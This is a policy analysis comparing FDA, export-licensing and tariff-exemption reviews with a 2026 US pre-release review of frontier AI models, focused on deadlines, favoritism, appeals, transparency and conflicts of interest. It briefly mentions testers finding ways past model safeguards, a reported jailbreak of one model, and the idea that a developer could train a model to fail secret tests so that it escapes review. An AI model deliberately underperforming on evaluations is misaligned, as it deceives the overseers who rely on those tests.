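Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the 10-month and six-month goals would stay the same through 2032. The proposal would add an outside study of first-round reviews, with recommendations for reducing refusals, missed dates and clock extensions. The final report would be due by March 2032, six months before the agreement ends, so it would mostly help the negotiators of the following agreement.

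The draft device agreement would raise the goal for the average total time of a 510(k) review from the current 112 days to 128 in fiscal year 2028, and would not return it to 112 until 2032. The FDA missed the 124-day goal for 2024 by 15 days, so the negotiators may have judged the current goal unrealistic. The draft would also replace the current agreement's specific hiring targets with regular reports on staff numbers, according to MedTech Dive.

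### What "up to 30 days" leaves open

The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 has little in common with these review deadlines, because it limits the government's access to a model and requires no decision. Developers who still feel they must wait for an answer need to know how the days are counted.

The review period presumably starts when the developer gives officials access, but the White House order does not specify what they must receive. A developer could provide an early version of its model and claim that the period has started, while officials could argue that it starts only when they have the finished model with its safeguards removed. A device review, by contrast, starts when the FDA has an acceptable file. The NSA also has no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, whereas BIS must tell an exporter within 14 days how the rules classify a product.

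It is also unclear what happens when testers find a problem. Suppose a developer gives officials access on March 1, and on March 21 they find a way past the model's safeguards. The developer returns a repaired version on April 2. The end of the period then depends on a rule that the order does not contain:

| Rule | Access ends |
|---|---|
| Every calendar day counts | March 31 |
| The clock pauses during the repair | April 12 |
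| The clock restarts with the repaired version | May 2 |

Under the first rule, officials would lose access two days before the repaired version arrived. Under the last rule, every repair could delay the developer by another month, which would discourage small improvements during the review. Pausing the clock seems the fairest of the three rules, provided someone also records the total wait.

The order's wording fits the first rule best, because the 30 days run back from the date the developer plans to release the model to its partners. But officials who want more time need only persuade the developer to change that date. OpenAI changed its plans in this way when it held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6.

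The effect of officials' silence depends on the review system. In export licensing, an agency that misses its 30-day deadline loses its say in the decision. In drug review, a product stays off the market if the deadline passes without a decision, because selling it still requires approval. The AI order requires no approval, so a developer should be free to release a model if officials don't respond, but Anthropic's experience with Fable makes that uncertain. A rule borrowed from export licensing would help. An agency that raised no reasoned objection to a version of a model within 30 days would lose its right to object to that version, unless new evidence emerged.

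Such a rule would be risky if the testers were short of staff, because dangerous models could pass for lack of time. The order sets no staffing level and provides no money, and officials must carry it out with whatever Congress appropriates. It expands a federal hiring program for cybersecurity specialists but does not assign any of them to test models. The Commerce Department's testing center is also small.

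Launches also tend to come in clusters. Anthropic and OpenAI released six models in September 2026. Outsiders do not know how many of them were covered models. If all six were, one team spending the full 30 days on each, one after another, would need 180 days. Three teams working at the same time would need 60 days. The second developer in line could therefore wait much longer than 30 days even if every review finished on time.

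The FDA deals with a similar problem by limiting how many submissions its deadline covers. Under the draft device agreement, it would answer 90% of the first 5,000 submissions of companies' early questions each year within 70 days, and most others as resources allowed. AI testers could likewise announce how many models they can review at once and let a developer launch on schedule if they have no capacity to review its model.

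Officials could also publish the number of reviews, the testers' working days and each developer's total wait without revealing anything about the secret tests. They would need to publish both measures of time. The FDA decided 99% of its 510(k) submissions from fiscal year 2024 on time, but the average company waited 12 days longer than the year before.

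## Whether reviewers favor established or well-connected firms

An agency can meet its target for average review time while some companies regularly wait longer than others. New and small companies may do worse for three reasons. The fixed costs of a review take a larger share of a small company's money. Reviewers may need less time with a company they already know. And officials may favor political allies, or companies that offer them something in return.

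Only political favor involves impropriety, but each of these can give established firms an advantage. That makes it hard to detect regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions are bent toward the interests of the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler advised scholars to infer a policy's real purpose from who benefits. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, used a mathematical model to show how this inference can fail, since large firms in the model benefit even when nobody has captured the regulator.

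### The fixed costs of approval

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) cites estimates that the 510(k) route for medical devices costs a company $24 million on average, and premarket approval $75 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $24 million is 0.24% of revenue; for one with $100 million, it is 24%. Even if reviewers treated both companies alike, the cost might lead the smaller one to drop its product.

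Rogers measured the effect of these costs by comparing devices whose rules the FDA had eased with similar devices whose rules had stayed the same. When the FDA moved moderate-risk products such as soft contact lenses out of its strictest class, patent filings and submissions for them rose by 200% relative to the comparison groups. Entry rose tenfold among companies with no previously approved device and fourfold among those that already had approval for another type of device. Smaller and less experienced firms increased their innovation the most. Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths.

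The FDA eased the rules only for devices it had watched on the market for years. The study therefore provides much evidence on who bears the cost of approval but little on whether a new and possibly dangerous product should skip approval.

For AI developers, the main fixed costs are probably the revenue lost while waiting and the staff who can work with the testers. A startup with 50 employees could hardly have matched the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised the government.

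### What reviewers know about a company

In Carpenter's model, a regulator watches trial results come in and decides when to approve a product. Approving a harmful product would permanently damage the regulator's reputation, so it benefits from waiting while it is unsure how dangerous the product is. It approves once its estimate of the danger falls to a threshold, which is lower when the regulator is more uncertain.

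The danger of each product has two parts, one specific to the product and one that reflects how careful the company is. The regulator learns about a company's carefulness from its earlier products. Carpenter measures the remaining uncertainty as a variance, which starts at 1 for an unknown company. For a company with M approved products and none under review, it is:

1 / (1 + M)

The regulator's uncertainty about a company falls to 0.5 after one approval, 0.2 after four and 0.1 after nine. If two equally careful companies submit equally safe products, the regulator will, on average, approve the familiar company's product sooner. A familiar company can even win approval sooner than an unknown one when its safety record is somewhat worse than average, because the regulator knows what to expect from it.

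Carpenter also found an advantage for the first drug to treat a disease. Patients with no treatment press the regulator hard for one, and the pressure eases once they have one that works. Large companies often enter new markets first, so they benefit from this too.

In the model, a regulator cannot withdraw an approval without lasting damage to itself. This assumption fits open-weight AI models better than ones like Fable 5, so officials should have less reason to delay a model like Fable 5 merely because they don't know its developer.

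*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the agency had approved more than 40% of the applications from companies with the highest sales, compared with 15% of those from small companies. A company with about six more past submissions than another could expect approval three months sooner. The FDA's familiarity with the large companies explained 30% to 55% of their advantage.

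The study found no consistent evidence that political influence mattered. The apparent effect of lobbying disappeared after adjustment for past submissions. Foreign companies, which cannot donate directly to American campaigns, got approval about two months faster than domestic ones. But the study used lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 to represent two decades. It also covered only drugs that companies had submitted, so it could not detect favoritism that led a company to give up before submitting.

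Leaving out unapproved products can greatly understate the effect of company size. When Carpenter and colleagues added drugs that the FDA had not approved, their estimate of that effect rose by more than 250%. Public records of AI launches have a similar gap, because they leave out any model that a developer dropped or weakened after talking to officials.

Deadlines may reduce the advantage established companies have in review. Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, studied drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 and found that companies which spent heavily on research and specialized in drugs got faster reviews. She thinks reviewers treated these traits as signs of a good application. Larger and more experienced companies also got faster reviews in those years (Olson 2002). Nearly all of these differences disappeared among drugs approved in the first three years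 after the 1992 user-fee law. Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, concludes that the reform made reviews more equal.

Other evidence suggests that the advantage shrank but did not disappear. Olson looked only at approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues, who also included drugs that were not approved, found that the benefit of past submissions fell by half after 1992, while the benefit of size stayed about the same. *Arbiter of science* (2012), a study of 839 drugs approved from 1990 to 2004, found that companies with a higher scientific reputation got faster approval. A reputation in unrelated fields helped more than one in the drug's own field, which is hard to explain if reviewers were making purely technical judgments.

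### The first device of its kind

Going first seems to help a drug but hurt a medical device. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in review than the devices that followed it. That implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of that length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

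The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. More of it came from the FDA and the company not knowing what evidence would be good enough, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study. After the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device, reviews of later entrants became about 40% faster, saving 6.1 months. Some of that improvement may have come from the FDA's better understanding of the devices, which it may have needed before it could write the guidance.

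Small companies seem to avoid going first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. In AI, a company that can afford only one frontier model would have a similar reason to let a richer rival go first and find out what officials want.

### Donations and tariff exemptions

The best evidence of political favor comes from trade policy. In 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative began letting importers apply for exemptions from President Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of 7,015 applications with the applicants' lobbying and campaign donations in the 2016 election cycle, well before the tariffs existed.

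Officials approved 14.6% of the applications. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, which would take an average applicant to about 18.5%. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points, to about 11.2%. Lobbying raised the chance of approval by 2.15 points. An approval added about $51 million to the market value of the median company.

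Lobbying could help for an innocent reason, since officials may learn useful facts from a company that talks to them. The penalty for donating to Democrats is harder to excuse, because giving to the other party doesn't weaken the facts in an application. Politics didn't fully control the process, though, since applications that met the official criteria also did better.

Fotak and colleagues ran the same analysis on exemptions from Trump's steel and aluminum tariffs and found no sign of favoritism. The Commerce Department, which decided on those exemptions, also handles export licenses and tests AI models.

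| | Tariffs on Chinese goods | Steel and aluminum tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | US Trade Representative | Commerce Department |
| Applications studied | 7,015 | 14,671 |
| Share approved | 14.6% | Just under 89% |
| Outside oversight | None that was effective | An inspector general |
| Effect of donations and lobbying | Clear | None found |

The study attributes the difference to better oversight and transparency at Commerce. That may be right, but Commerce also approved almost everyone, so it had little room to favor some firms over others. A summary of the study for the Cato Institute adds that the findings cover only one administration.

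Researchers would have trouble repeating this work for export licenses, because the law keeps most information about individual applications confidential. Commerce posted the steel and aluminum requests online, where anyone could compare them.

### Vouchers and chip licenses

In June 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced national priority vouchers for drugs. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, the vouchers could shorten approval to as little as one month for medicines that support "U.S. national interests." An ordinary priority review takes about eight months. The criteria listed by Public Citizen, a consumer group, include unmet public health needs, more innovative cures and more drug manufacturing in the United States. Many drugs fit these goals, so officials have wide discretion over which ones to pick.

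Fierce Pharma's *Lawmakers probe FDA's new priority voucher program* reports that fifteen companies had received vouchers by November 2025, when two members of Congress wrote to Makary with concerns about corruption and rushed reviews. That month, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk got vouchers for obesity drugs on the same day that they announced price cuts at the White House. A drug's price doesn't affect how quickly reviewers can establish that it is safe, though cheaper drugs do benefit the public. A small company with nothing to offer the White House could wait longer with an equally good product.

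Critics inside and outside the FDA say politics has affected the reviews themselves. Richard Pazdur, formerly the agency's top drug regulator, said the firewall between political appointees and reviewers had been breached (Sutter 2026, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*). STAT News reported that agency leaders, not the review team, voted on the first drug in the priority voucher program, according to a summary by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Rep. Jake Auchincloss has charged that the administration uses vouchers to score political wins, according to a May 2026 article posted by his office.

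The FDA has defended its processes and says its general power to carry out drug law and promote public health is enough to authorize the program, although Congress created the agency's other priority programs by statute. Early in 2026 outside experts still found the selection process murky, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). By June the FDA was holding a public meeting and taking written comments. One comment, CSPI's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), opposes the pilot partly for rewarding national priorities outside the agency's job.

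The government has bargained more openly over chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licenses. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. He defended the deal by calling Nvidia's H20 chip obsolete, which implied that selling it carried little risk. Critics replied that a payment does not make a dangerous export safer, and that the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for license applications. In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25% share. The next month he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, which let the government collect money on chips passing through the United States on their way to China.

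A bargain like this can favor large companies even if officials have no hostility toward small ones. Nvidia could give up 15% of a very large sum and still profit, and its chief executive could discuss the terms with the president in person. A small exporter with the same legal case has less to offer and would probably wait in the ordinary queue.

### Testing agreements and trusted partners

Five developers had agreements with the government's testing center by May 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Center for American Progress also counts Meta and Nvidia among the American companies developing frontier models, but NIST did not name either of them, or Amazon, in its announcements. All three are among the world's largest companies, so their absence is not evidence of a bias toward big firms. There is also no public sign that the center turned anyone away.

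If Carpenter's reasoning applies, the five companies gain a little trust with every test, because the testers learn how carefully each one works. A newcomer would start without that trust. But familiarity offers limited protection. Anthropic was one of the two companies the center had known longest, and it was the one whose models went offline in June. Political appointees made that decision, and they may have known or cared little about what the testers had learned.

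The choice of trusted partners leaves more room for favoritism because the June executive order neither defines the term nor gives criteria for selection, as Just Security points out. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves to be selected. Companies with lobbyists in Washington can follow that advice most easily, despite the order's provision for community banks and rural hospitals.

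Early access is worth more to some partners than others. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a bank needs 20 days to find and fix a serious flaw using a new model, and attackers need five days after the public launch to start exploiting it. Without early access, the bank is exposed for 15 days. If each day carries a 0.1% chance of an attack that would cost $500 million, the expected loss is about $7.5 million, which the bank would avoid by getting the model 15 days early.

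The bank can benefit without hurting other banks, which also become safer if it reports a flaw in software they all use. But a security firm sells protection. If it alone can use a model that finds flaws its rivals miss, it can take their customers, and its advantage grows with every week they wait for access. An unfair choice of partners would therefore distort competition more among security firms than among banks. Officials could admit every security firm that meets the same requirements, but each additional user would make a leak or misuse of the model more likely.

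### Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026

Officials gave Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI a request. There is reason to suspect favoritism, because a federal court found unconstitutional retaliation in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

But the two cases also differed in ways that a neutral official might have cared about:

- Fable 5 was already public, while GPT-5.6 had not launched.
- Amazon had reported a specific way around Fable's safeguards. No similar report about GPT-5.6 is publicly known.
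- Anthropic refused an informal request to withdraw its models. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch.
- Anthropic was the first to offer the public a model at the level of Mythos. Stern's findings suggest that pioneers have a harder time when reviewers have no settled standard, and OpenAI had two weeks to learn from what happened.

Some of these differences may themselves reflect favoritism. If officials had trusted Anthropic more, for example, they might have given it more than 90 minutes to respond, and it might then have agreed.

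The results were also less one-sided than the order and the request suggest. Fable 5 returned to the public eight days before GPT-5.6 became widely available. Officials who wanted to give OpenAI the market would presumably have kept Fable 5 offline longer. But Anthropic had to cut off customers who were already using its product, a harm that OpenAI avoided.

One comparison is weak evidence of favoritism. Suppose officials who favored OpenAI would treat Anthropic more harshly 90% of the time, and neutral officials would do so 50% of the time by chance. Someone who initially thought favoritism was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 64% after seeing Anthropic treated more harshly once. If the reported jailbreak and Anthropic's refusal would have led neutral officials to treat it more harshly 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 53%. Under the first assumptions, five independent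 comparisons with the same result would raise it to 95%, but there was only one in June.

Political connections may also have affected whom officials listened to. Amazon's chief executive could reach the treasury secretary by phone. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so the call is not an obvious case of a company using the government against a rival. He may simply have passed on useful information, the innocent explanation Fotak and colleagues consider for lobbying. But an unknown researcher with the same report might have waited much longer for a reply.

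The June events show that officials were free to play favorites, because no public standard required them to treat the two companies alike. The dates and outcomes do not show whether they did, since that depends on their motives. The case for favoritism would be much stronger if officials knew of a similar jailbreak in another company's equally capable public model and left that model online.

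## Published standards, written reasons and appeals

To check a reviewer for favoritism, an outsider needs to know what test the reviewer applied, why each applicant passed or failed, and how similar applicants fared. A company that feels wronged also needs a way to appeal, preferably to someone other than the official who decided against it.

American law gives drug and device companies most of these protections. It gives exporters far fewer, and the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's models offline.

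### The test an applicant must pass

Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lists the grounds on which the FDA may refuse a new drug. The main ones are that the company has not shown the drug to be safe, or that it lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its label claims. The act defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including clinical trials. Since 1997, one such trial with confirmatory evidence can be enough. Reviewers still have to judge how much risk a benefit justifies, and could honestly disagree about the same drug, but a company knows years in advance what kind of evidence to collect.

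For most devices that need its review, the FDA instead compares the new device with an older one. Under section 513(i), the two are substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. If the technology differs, the company must show that its device is as safe and effective as the older one and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. A newcomer can pick an older device from the FDA's public database and compare its own product with it.

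BIS, the Commerce Department's export licensing bureau, publishes a long list of controlled items and its policy for each kind of item and destination. An exporter can usually work out whether it needs a license. Whether it will get one is harder to predict, because under many of the policies BIS commits only to reviewing each case for risk to national security or foreign policy. Even the need for a license is not certain, because BIS can issue an is-informed letter requiring one for something that needed none the day before.

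For AI models, the best public evidence of the standard is secondhand. People briefed on White House meetings with industry told Axios in August that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art." If the best existing model completes 80 of 100 hacking tasks and a newcomer's model completes 70, the newcomer cannot tell from that definition whether its model is covered. So even developers who are inside the process and know its procedure may not know the threshold for coverage.

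### Reasons for a refusal

When the FDA turns down a drug, its regulations generally require the complete response letter to describe every specific deficiency the agency has found. Where possible, the letter must also recommend what the company could do about them.

Device companies have a similar right under section 517A, which Congress added in 2012. The FDA must give a "substantive summary" of the scientific and regulatory reasons for a significant decision, including any serious disagreements and how the agency resolved them. It must provide this summary only to the applicant and only on request.

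BIS sends an exporter a notice of intent to deny before a refusal becomes final. It must cite the legal basis and say whether any changes to the application would make it reconsider. It explains the specific considerations behind the decision only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. A company that receives the notice on March 1 has until March 21 to respond. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the denial becomes final on April 15, and the company has until May 30 to appeal.

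These notices can leave out a lot. In an article published by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, a former chair of the interagency committee that settles licensing disputes wrote that companies learn the decision but not the concerns that individual agencies raised. A refusal may rest on intelligence about a foreign buyer, and a full explanation could expose the source. But withholding those concerns makes it hard for a company to correct a factual mistake.

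Anthropic did not get even this notice in June. The procedure covers only companies that have applied for a license, and an is-informed letter arrives before the company has applied.

### Appeals inside the agency

A drug company that disagrees with the FDA can appeal through formal dispute resolution, which takes the question up the management chain one level at a time. The agency aims to answer 90% of these appeals within 30 days. The company can also request a formal hearing if the FDA refuses approval, though the agency may deny the request if it sees no real dispute about the facts.

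Few companies want a hearing, since fixing the application is usually quicker. Vanda, the maker of the sleep drug Hetlioz, requested one after the FDA refused in 2019 to approve the drug for jet lag. The FDA denied the request, and the federal appeals court in Washington set aside the denial in August 2025. The case shows that courts will enforce the right to a hearing, but most companies could not wait six years, and an AI model would be outdated long before then.

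Device companies have a faster way to appeal. They can ask a more senior official to review a significant decision within 30 days of it. The official generally has 45 days to answer, or 30 days after a meeting if the company requests one.

In export licensing, government agencies have most of the opportunities to appeal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page, the chair considers the agencies' recommendations and anything the applicant says in person at an open session. For emerging technology, a category that could include AI models, the Operating Committee may decide by majority vote, according to the statute reproduced by vLex. Voting gives the Pentagon or the State Department a check on Commerce, but only the agencies can appeal at this stage.

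The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules let the company ask the under secretary of commerce to reconsider once the bureau has acted. The under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, runs the bureau. Lutnick, Kessler's boss, signed the June letter. If Anthropic had appealed, and if the rules treat such a letter as an action by the bureau, Kessler would have had to decide whether to overrule Lutnick. The interagency vote would not have helped either, because Kessler thinks other departments have no formal say over these letters.

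### What a court can review

When the FDA issues a final order refusing to approve a drug, the company has 60 days to appeal to a federal appeals court. The court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. For medical devices, anyone harmed by certain orders, including orders on substantial equivalence, has 30 days to seek court review. Judges rarely question the agency's scientific judgments, but they can require it to follow its own procedures.

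A medical device case shows how a clearance can be protected from sudden withdrawal. In 2008 the FDA cleared a knee implant called Menaflex after members of Congress had pressed the agency on the company's behalf. The FDA later decided that the clearance was a mistake and rescinded it. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), the appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency had to use the formal process for reclassifying a device, with public notice and comment. By contrast, Anthropic says it had explicit approval for Fable 5, and it lost that approval within hours of a phone call.

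If a medical device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it immediately, but must offer a hearing within ten days. Under that rule, Anthropic could have had a hearing by June 22.

Exporters have no comparable protection. The 2018 export-control law, as printed by GovInfo, exempts licensing from the usual rules on public comment, agency hearings and court review (5 U.S.C. 553–559 and 701–706). A company has more protection against a civil penalty than against a license refusal, because if it is accused of breaking the export rules, it gets a hearing on the record before it has to pay.

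The exemption predates the 2018 law. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, wrote that licensing decisions under the previous export law were "final and unreviewable." ACUS adopted formal recommendations on the subject in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991). Congress nevertheless included an exemption in the 2018 law.

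A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, argued that the directive exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). But a company normally can't ask a judge whether the decision was arbitrary or whether officials treated a rival better on the same facts, which are the most useful questions for a company that suspects favoritism.

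Another possibility is a due process claim like the one Ralls won over its wind farms, but Ralls already owned the property that the government ordered it to sell. The Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic would have had a better argument about the American customers it had to cut off.

### Records that outsiders can inspect

The FDA must publish its internal reviews, including disagreements within the review team, within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. In June 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although its statisticians had found the evidence of effectiveness inadequate. One statistician's objection had been public since an advisory committee meeting in November 2020. The agency released the reviews, which recorded the disagreement, about two weeks after the approval.

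Until recently the FDA kept most refusals private. FDA researchers reported in the *BMJ* in 2015 that companies' announcements left out about 85% of the points in the agency's refusal letters. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, known as complete response letters, all for products it later approved. In September it added 89 for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters promptly, with trade secrets removed, so a company can now compare its refusal with a competitor's.

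The 2015 finding is a warning for AI testing, where the public still relies on the company's own account, as it did for Fable's safeguards. The testing center might have published its own assessment, but officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the June executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

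The FDA publishes its device clearances and summaries of the supporting evidence, but much less about refusals. The law keeps export license applications confidential unless the Commerce Department finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees can request the files, so the main outside check on whether applicants are treated equally is a committee with the time and interest to review them.

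| Safeguard | Drugs | Devices (510(k)) | Exports | AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | Safety and substantial evidence of effectiveness | Substantial equivalence | Public lists, broad security criteria | None published |
| Written reasons | Specific deficiencies | Summary on request | Legal basis, with details if security allows | No public duty |
| Appeal | Senior officials, then possibly a hearing | More senior official | Head of the bureau | None published |
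| Court | Appeals court | Appeals court | Mainly claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution | Order creates no right to sue |
| Public record | Approval reviews and many refusals | Summaries of cleared devices | Applications confidential | Framework withheld |

Export licensing has the fewest outside checks of the three established systems, and the AI framework has even fewer on paper. This matters because export controls back the framework, so a developer that declines the voluntary process risks being subject to export licensing instead.

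### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act. On August 7 it asked four agencies for the text, the names of participants and the legal authority behind the program, and on September 1 it sued. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) stresses that the group wanted only the procedure around the classified benchmarks and thresholds, not the benchmarks and thresholds themselves. It quotes a White House official as saying that the material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

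The wording of the executive order gave the group some support. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) points out that the order calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not describe the voluntary framework as classified. The White House also planned to share the details with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

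Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, explained in a sworn statement why this matters to companies outside the process (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026). He says he learned of the June shutdown when Fable stopped working in the middle of four large projects. He still does not know why some organizations regained access to Mythos 5 before his company did, or whether his competitors were among them. He also can't tell whether to move engineers from product development to building a backup in case of another shutdown. Rothrock has an interest in the outcome as a customer, but he takes no position on how strict the rules should be.

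In September the government released 132 pages from the White House science office. Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that they were almost entirely redacted and revealed little beyond the involvement of two senior officials. The two sides then narrowed the request. But on October 30 the administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

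Its letter came with an index, a list that describes each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberations and related privileges |
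| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and related privileges |
| 28 records naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

The government said it could not release any part of the 60 pages. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

### What the index reveals

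Bot Mutiny describes the 28 records as emails to AI labs, plus one Commerce Department letter, that identify partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. They begin on June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the partial return of Mythos 5. The records support Altman's reported remark that the government was approving customers one by one. The emails continued for more than six weeks after officials finished the voluntary framework, so the practice outlasted the improvised talks of June.

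The index is weaker evidence about public launches, because an official can decide which customers get a model early without deciding when everyone else gets it. But the White House said in July that companies needed no permission for the scope or timing of their releases, which is hard to reconcile with a list of cleared customers.

The stated reason for withholding the names is that they come from confidential customer lists that companies gave the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that developers proposed many of the partners and officials approved them. If so, a security firm that wants early access may first have to be a customer of an AI lab that can nominate it, and any favoritism could begin with the lab's choice of nominees.

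The only record the government cites on legal authority is the draft order from May, which predates both the signed order and the framework. Officials may have relied on legal advice in other documents that the search did not cover. But from what the government has cited, the public cannot tell which statute, if any, officials believe supports the review.

### How strong the government's grounds are

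National security is the strongest ground for withholding the material, because courts usually defer to officials' predictions of harm. The unnamed official who said in August that the material was unclassified may have been speaking loosely, and a mostly unclassified document can contain a classified passage. Officials can also classify a document after someone requests it, but a 2009 executive order requires them to do so one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. The order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition.

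The claim about internal deliberations looks weaker for the finished framework than for the draft order. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that the protection for deliberations covers advice leading up to a decision but not the policy an agency adopts and applies. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents. But in 2013 a federal court in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely as working policy. The AI framework has circulated even further if companies received it.

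The cybersecurity statute protects information about threats and defenses that companies share with the government. A seven-page procedure written by officials does not obviously fit that description. Customer lists fit the exemption for confidential business information much better, although the government's decision to clear a customer did not come from the company.

### What officials could publish

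Officials could publish most of the procedure without helping anyone cheat on a hacking test or showing attackers which systems the tests examine. An examining board can similarly publish its syllabus and pass mark without releasing the questions. Officials could state what a developer must submit, who decides whether a model is covered, when the 30 days start, what it means if the government doesn't respond, and which statute they rely on.

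The threshold for review is harder to publish, because a developer that knew the exact test tasks could train its model to fail them and escape review. But officials could publish a description of the level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the tasks secret. They could give each developer its own result in writing, with a classified annex for employees who have security clearances.

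Publishing the partners' names would reveal to foreign spies which organizations hold an unusually capable model. Officials could withhold the names and still publish the admission requirements, the number of partners in each sector and how to apply. Rothrock would then know whether a company like his could qualify.

Publishing the outcome of each review would be the most direct way to show equal treatment, but so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which company an anonymous entry described. Congress or an inspector general could instead compare the full files in private and report whether similar models got similar treatment. Drug companies have less need for this kind of outside comparison now that they can read one another's refusal letters.

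## Conflict-of-interest rules and the independence of reviewers

Conflict-of-interest rules keep officials out of decisions from which they could gain, so nobody has to prove a bad motive afterward. A bad motive is hard to prove by comparing past decisions, because the comparison can show that similar companies got different treatment but rarely shows why.

### Deciding a matter that affects one's own money

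The main federal rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208. The Federal Labor Relations Authority's *Conflict of Interest Statues* reproduces its text, which bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Advising and investigating count as taking part, so the statute covers people who test a model as well as those who decide what to do about it. The interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner count as the official's own, as do those of any organization with which the official is negotiating for a job. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

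Officials usually comply with conflict-of-interest rules by withdrawing from the decision, which is called recusal. *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (Office of Government Ethics, 2016) requires them to withdraw if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on their interest. An official with a large stake in Anthropic could not have helped decide when Fable 5 would return, and might also have had to stay out of the decision on GPT-5.6, since a delay for OpenAI could help Anthropic.

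An official can own up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in a company and still act on a matter involving it. Holdings in diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their value. The $15,000 exemption doesn't cover shares in private companies, so even a small stake in a private AI startup can require recusal.

An official can also ask for a waiver, but must fully disclose the interest. Whoever is responsible for the appointment must then find, in writing and in advance, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the official's integrity. For outside experts on advisory committees, the test is whether the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone can request a copy of either kind of waiver. Notes in the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) show that presidents have delegated their own waiver power to agency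 heads and, for White House staff and presidential committees, to the White House counsel, who works for the same president as the officials seeking those waivers.

Section 202(c) excludes the president and vice president from the conflict-of-interest rule in section 208. When Trump told Lutnick to call Anthropic's chief executive on June 12, the rule applied to Lutnick but not to Trump.

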